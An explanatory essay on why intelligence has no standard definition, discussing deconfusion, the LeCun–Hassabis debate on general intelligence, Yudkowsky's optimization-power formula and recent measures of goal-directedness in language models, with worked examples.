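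Soares uses infinity as an example. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that eight is zero. Soares thinks even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about such questions. Georg Cantor later worked out exact rules for the sizes of infinite collections, under which subtracting one infinite size from another has no definite answer. Soares also describes how Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell turned into a few lines of mathematics. Soares thinks the field could progress quickly only after that.

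None of this implies that a missing formula is a sign of confusion, though the wiki page *Deconfusion* comes closer to claiming that. It reports that researchers who study the foundations of agency strongly expect certain formal definitions to exist, and it says they haven't found them because they are "still very confused".

But Soares didn't apply this reasoning to intelligence. He listed "isn't intelligence an incoherent concept" among the things people said in 1998 that now sound confused, and wrote that a 14-year-old can avoid that confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That book argues mostly in ordinary prose, so if he is right, people can think more clearly about intelligence without agreeing on a formula.

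Formalizing too early can also hide confusion. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, adamShimi, an alignment researcher with a PhD in theoretical computer science, warns that people rush to write down a formula and then study the formula instead of the idea. He admits he did this with goal-directedness. He repeated the warning in a later post, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021). In the comments, MIRI's Rob Bensinger offered Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect as an example of real deconfusion. adamShimi replied that, according to newer work at MIRI itself, Pearl's account leaves things out and makes unwarranted assumptions.

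### One thing, several things or a clear enough idea

Some people who accept that intelligence has no standard definition think it is a single property that nobody has yet captured to everyone's satisfaction. Legg and Hutter also treat it as a single property, but they believe their equation captures it.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the phrase "suitcase words" for words such as "consciousness", into which people pack many different mental processes. If "intelligence" is a suitcase word, no single formula will satisfy everyone, because people mean different things by it.

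Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the single word "intelligence" is useful for describing people even if it covers several abilities. Machines' abilities are much more uneven. In Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A concept that worked well enough for comparing people may therefore have become unclear only when people applied it to machines.

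Others think an informal concept can be clear enough to use without a formula. adamShimi takes this view of alignment research, crediting less formal thinking with most of the big insights and arguments. Soares's remark about Bostrom's book suggests something similar about intelligence, but the same update describes MIRI's goal as resolving "fundamental confusions around alignment and intelligence." Soares evidently thought the concept was clear enough to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous, but not to work out how to make it safe.

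### Whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks on a podcast in December 2025. He describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, but he denies that humans have a general form of it. For example, he thinks people play chess badly because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

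Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, but argued that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, because its architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

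A few weeks later, LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". People feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only compared with other humans, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

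The two sides mostly agree about the facts, including that computers beat Carlsen and that finite systems specialize. They disagree about how much a system must be able to do to count as general, and neither standard is very useful. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop could run any learning program, so it would count as general by Hassabis's standard. No finite system could meet LeCun's standard. In everyday use, generality is a matter of degree, and a person has much more of it than Deep Blue.

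Goldfeder and colleagues also require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. They reject universal intelligence as infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. This treats the measure as a target, but it is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if no system can reach the top, just as a thermometer is useful even though nothing can be infinitely hot. Their stronger objection is that a definition should come with a practical way to measure progress, which Legg and Hutter had conceded theirs did not yet have.

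They propose aiming instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps in what people can do. The speed at which a system learns new tasks would indicate progress toward it. But someone has to decide which tasks are important, much as users of Chollet's formula have to set its task values.

### A chess computer, a language model and a newborn

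One way to compare the three proposals is to rank Deep Blue, a pretrained language model and a newborn child under each. The results below for universal intelligence (Υ) and Chollet's formula are inferred from the definitions, not measured.

| | Chess computer | Language model | Newborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Fails | Can pass | Fails |
| Universal intelligence (Υ) | Very low | Probably higher | Depends on when rewards come |
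| Chollet's formula | Zero for chess | Depends on how one treats pretraining | Probably highest on everyday human tasks |

The imitation game puts the language model first and can't rank the other two.

Υ counts every reward an agent ever collects. A newborn can't yet press a button on purpose, so it would collect almost nothing in environments that give rewards only early on. In environments that give rewards over decades, it would grow up and could do very well. Its score therefore depends on how much weight the reference machine gives to each kind of environment.

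Under Chollet's formula, Deep Blue scores nothing for chess because its programmers supplied the solution. A newborn would probably score higher than a language model, because the child starts with little knowledge and learns to talk from millions of words, while language models train on trillions.

Most of these disagreements can be discovered without running a test. Two people can agree on roughly what a newborn can do today and what it will probably be able to do in ten years, and still disagree about whether it is more intelligent than a language model. Their disagreement is about the concept, because one means present ability and the other means the ability to learn. LeCun uses the second meaning. In a post that The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* describes, he says that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence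 shows in solving new problems without prior training.

Disagreements about measurement are different, because more information could settle them. Two people who accept Chollet's concept may disagree about how intelligent GPT-6 Astra is because they don't know whether OpenAI trained it on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's training records could settle that question, but no records could settle whether a newborn's future abilities should count toward its intelligence.

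None of the proposals ranks the chess computer first, at least on a natural reference machine. Even people who disagree about newborns mostly agree that a machine that can only play chess isn't very intelligent. The concept is clear in some cases and unclear in others. The unclear cases look more manageable if "intelligence" covers at least two quantities, what a system can do now and how well it can learn. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black similarly separated temperature from the quantity of heat, which people had often confused, and physicists could then measure both.

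### Optimization power

Two related concepts avoid the word "intelligence" and its everyday associations. If that word were the main obstacle, their formal definitions should have had more success.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a measure of optimization power in 2008. The idea in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) is that a powerful mind steers the world into outcomes that it prefers and that would rarely come about by chance. To measure this, one ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved:

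optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent achieves its fourth favourite. Four outcomes, including that one, are at least as good, so the fraction is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. At 20 bits, a random choice would do as well about once in a million attempts.

The formula is simple, but its result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a robot makes a cup of tea. If the only possible outcomes are "tea" and "no tea", the robot scores 1 bit. If the outcomes instead include 1,023 ways of failing to make tea, it scores 10 bits for the same cup. Applying the formula also requires knowing what the agent wants. If someone assumes that a stone wants to be exactly where it is, the stone gets the highest possible score.

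A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that checkers requires no optimization power, because a program can now play it provably correctly, apparently as mechanically as water runs downhill. This misapplies the formula, which measures how rare the outcome is, not how the agent reached it. But the comment does show that some people expect such a measure to reflect how hard a problem is to solve, which the formula doesn't do.

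Most of the evidence of uptake is discussion on the forum where Yudkowsky published. In *How to measure optimisation power*, someone asked whether there was a "fully defined agreed upon measure". One respondent called Yudkowsky's attempt "of little practical use" and preferred Legg's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a test based on universal intelligence. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* later reviewed several proposals and asked whether optimization might have a consistent scale, as information does. It also added a default for comparison, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing, which simply counting outcomes lacks. The follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, reported "negative evidence" that looking for a counterpart to Shannon's theory would be fruitful.

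Soares provides more direct evidence. Ten years after his colleague defined optimization power, he wrote that he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense if anyone pushed him to explain what he meant by "optimization". The formula had evidently not removed the confusion, even at the institute where its author worked.

### Goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is how far a system acts in pursuit of a goal. It matters in AI safety because many feared harms involve a system that persistently pursues the wrong goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

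Their example is a mouse with cheese either on its left or on its right. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. To measure its goal-directedness, one first draws up a causal model, which specifies that the cheese's position affects the mouse's choice and that both affect whether it gets the cheese. One then imagines mice that want the cheese and succeed at various rates, but are otherwise as random as possible. This randomness, or entropy, keeps the model from assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. Finally, one compares how well the best of these models predicts the real mouse with how well random guessing does. With natural logarithms, the score is

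(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided it would score the same, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero if the mouse can't affect the result. They tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff, where the score fell as they made an agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for anything.

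They also explained that the measure is hard to apply to language models because its result depends on which variables one examines. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would reveal very little. And if researchers overlook the variable that the system's behavior is actually directed toward, the score may be misleadingly low.

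Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined the concept differently, as a system's tendency to use the abilities it has. They wanted to separate a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't make the effort:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, the model could reach 17 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, and it builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

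The two measures can give the same mouse different scores. Suppose the mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, applied to the cheese's location and the mouse's direction, gives it 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. Everitt and colleagues' measure gives it 1, because the mouse does as well as its sense of smell allows. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, so the difference doesn't come from rival groups of researchers.

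In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants cheese now or only to stop being hungry. They also put two mice in the same grid, each reacting to the other. To predict one mouse, an observer has to model its beliefs about the other mouse, which has beliefs about the first, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. One of their less damaging examples is that when there is no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero in that case, indicating a lack of evidence, which seems right.

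Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there was still "no established methodology" for attributing goals to AI agents. They cited both earlier measures but relied mainly on others, such as the share of an agent's moves that were optimal. They also examined the model's internal activity, since behaviour alone may not reveal its goal. In one test, a language model had to cross a grid containing a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. These moves could mean that getting the key was one of its goals or that it was confused about the task.

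Goal-directedness has a somewhat better record than optimization power, because researchers have measured it in working language models within a few years. But they keep replacing one another's definitions, and each definition still leaves open a choice that can change the result. Avoiding the word "intelligence" has not been enough to produce a standard.

### How much a missing standard can show

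The lack of a standard definition is weak evidence that a concept is unclear if clear concepts often lack one too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of unclear concepts and 60% of clear ones never get a standard definition. Someone who thought a concept was 50% likely to be unclear, and then learned that it had no standard definition, should raise that probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

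Nobody knows the real figures, and famous cases are a poor guide to them. Computability, entropy and learnability are well known partly because their definitions succeeded. People rarely record the clear ideas that nobody formalized. "Chair" is probably one of them, since people nearly always agree on what counts as a chair and have no use for an equation. Other clear concepts may have good formulas that go unused because nobody needs the results.

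Formalizing a sound concept can also take a long time. Soares points out that Archimedes could already do useful work in what is now calculus, nearly two thousand years before anyone turned it into a simple formal method. In the meantime, anyone who took the lack of a formal method as a sign of confusion would have been wrong about Archimedes, whose intuitions were mostly right.

The case of the newborn is better evidence than limited uptake that the concept of intelligence is unclear. People who know the same facts about the child disagree about its intelligence, and they would still do so even if every laboratory adopted the same formula.
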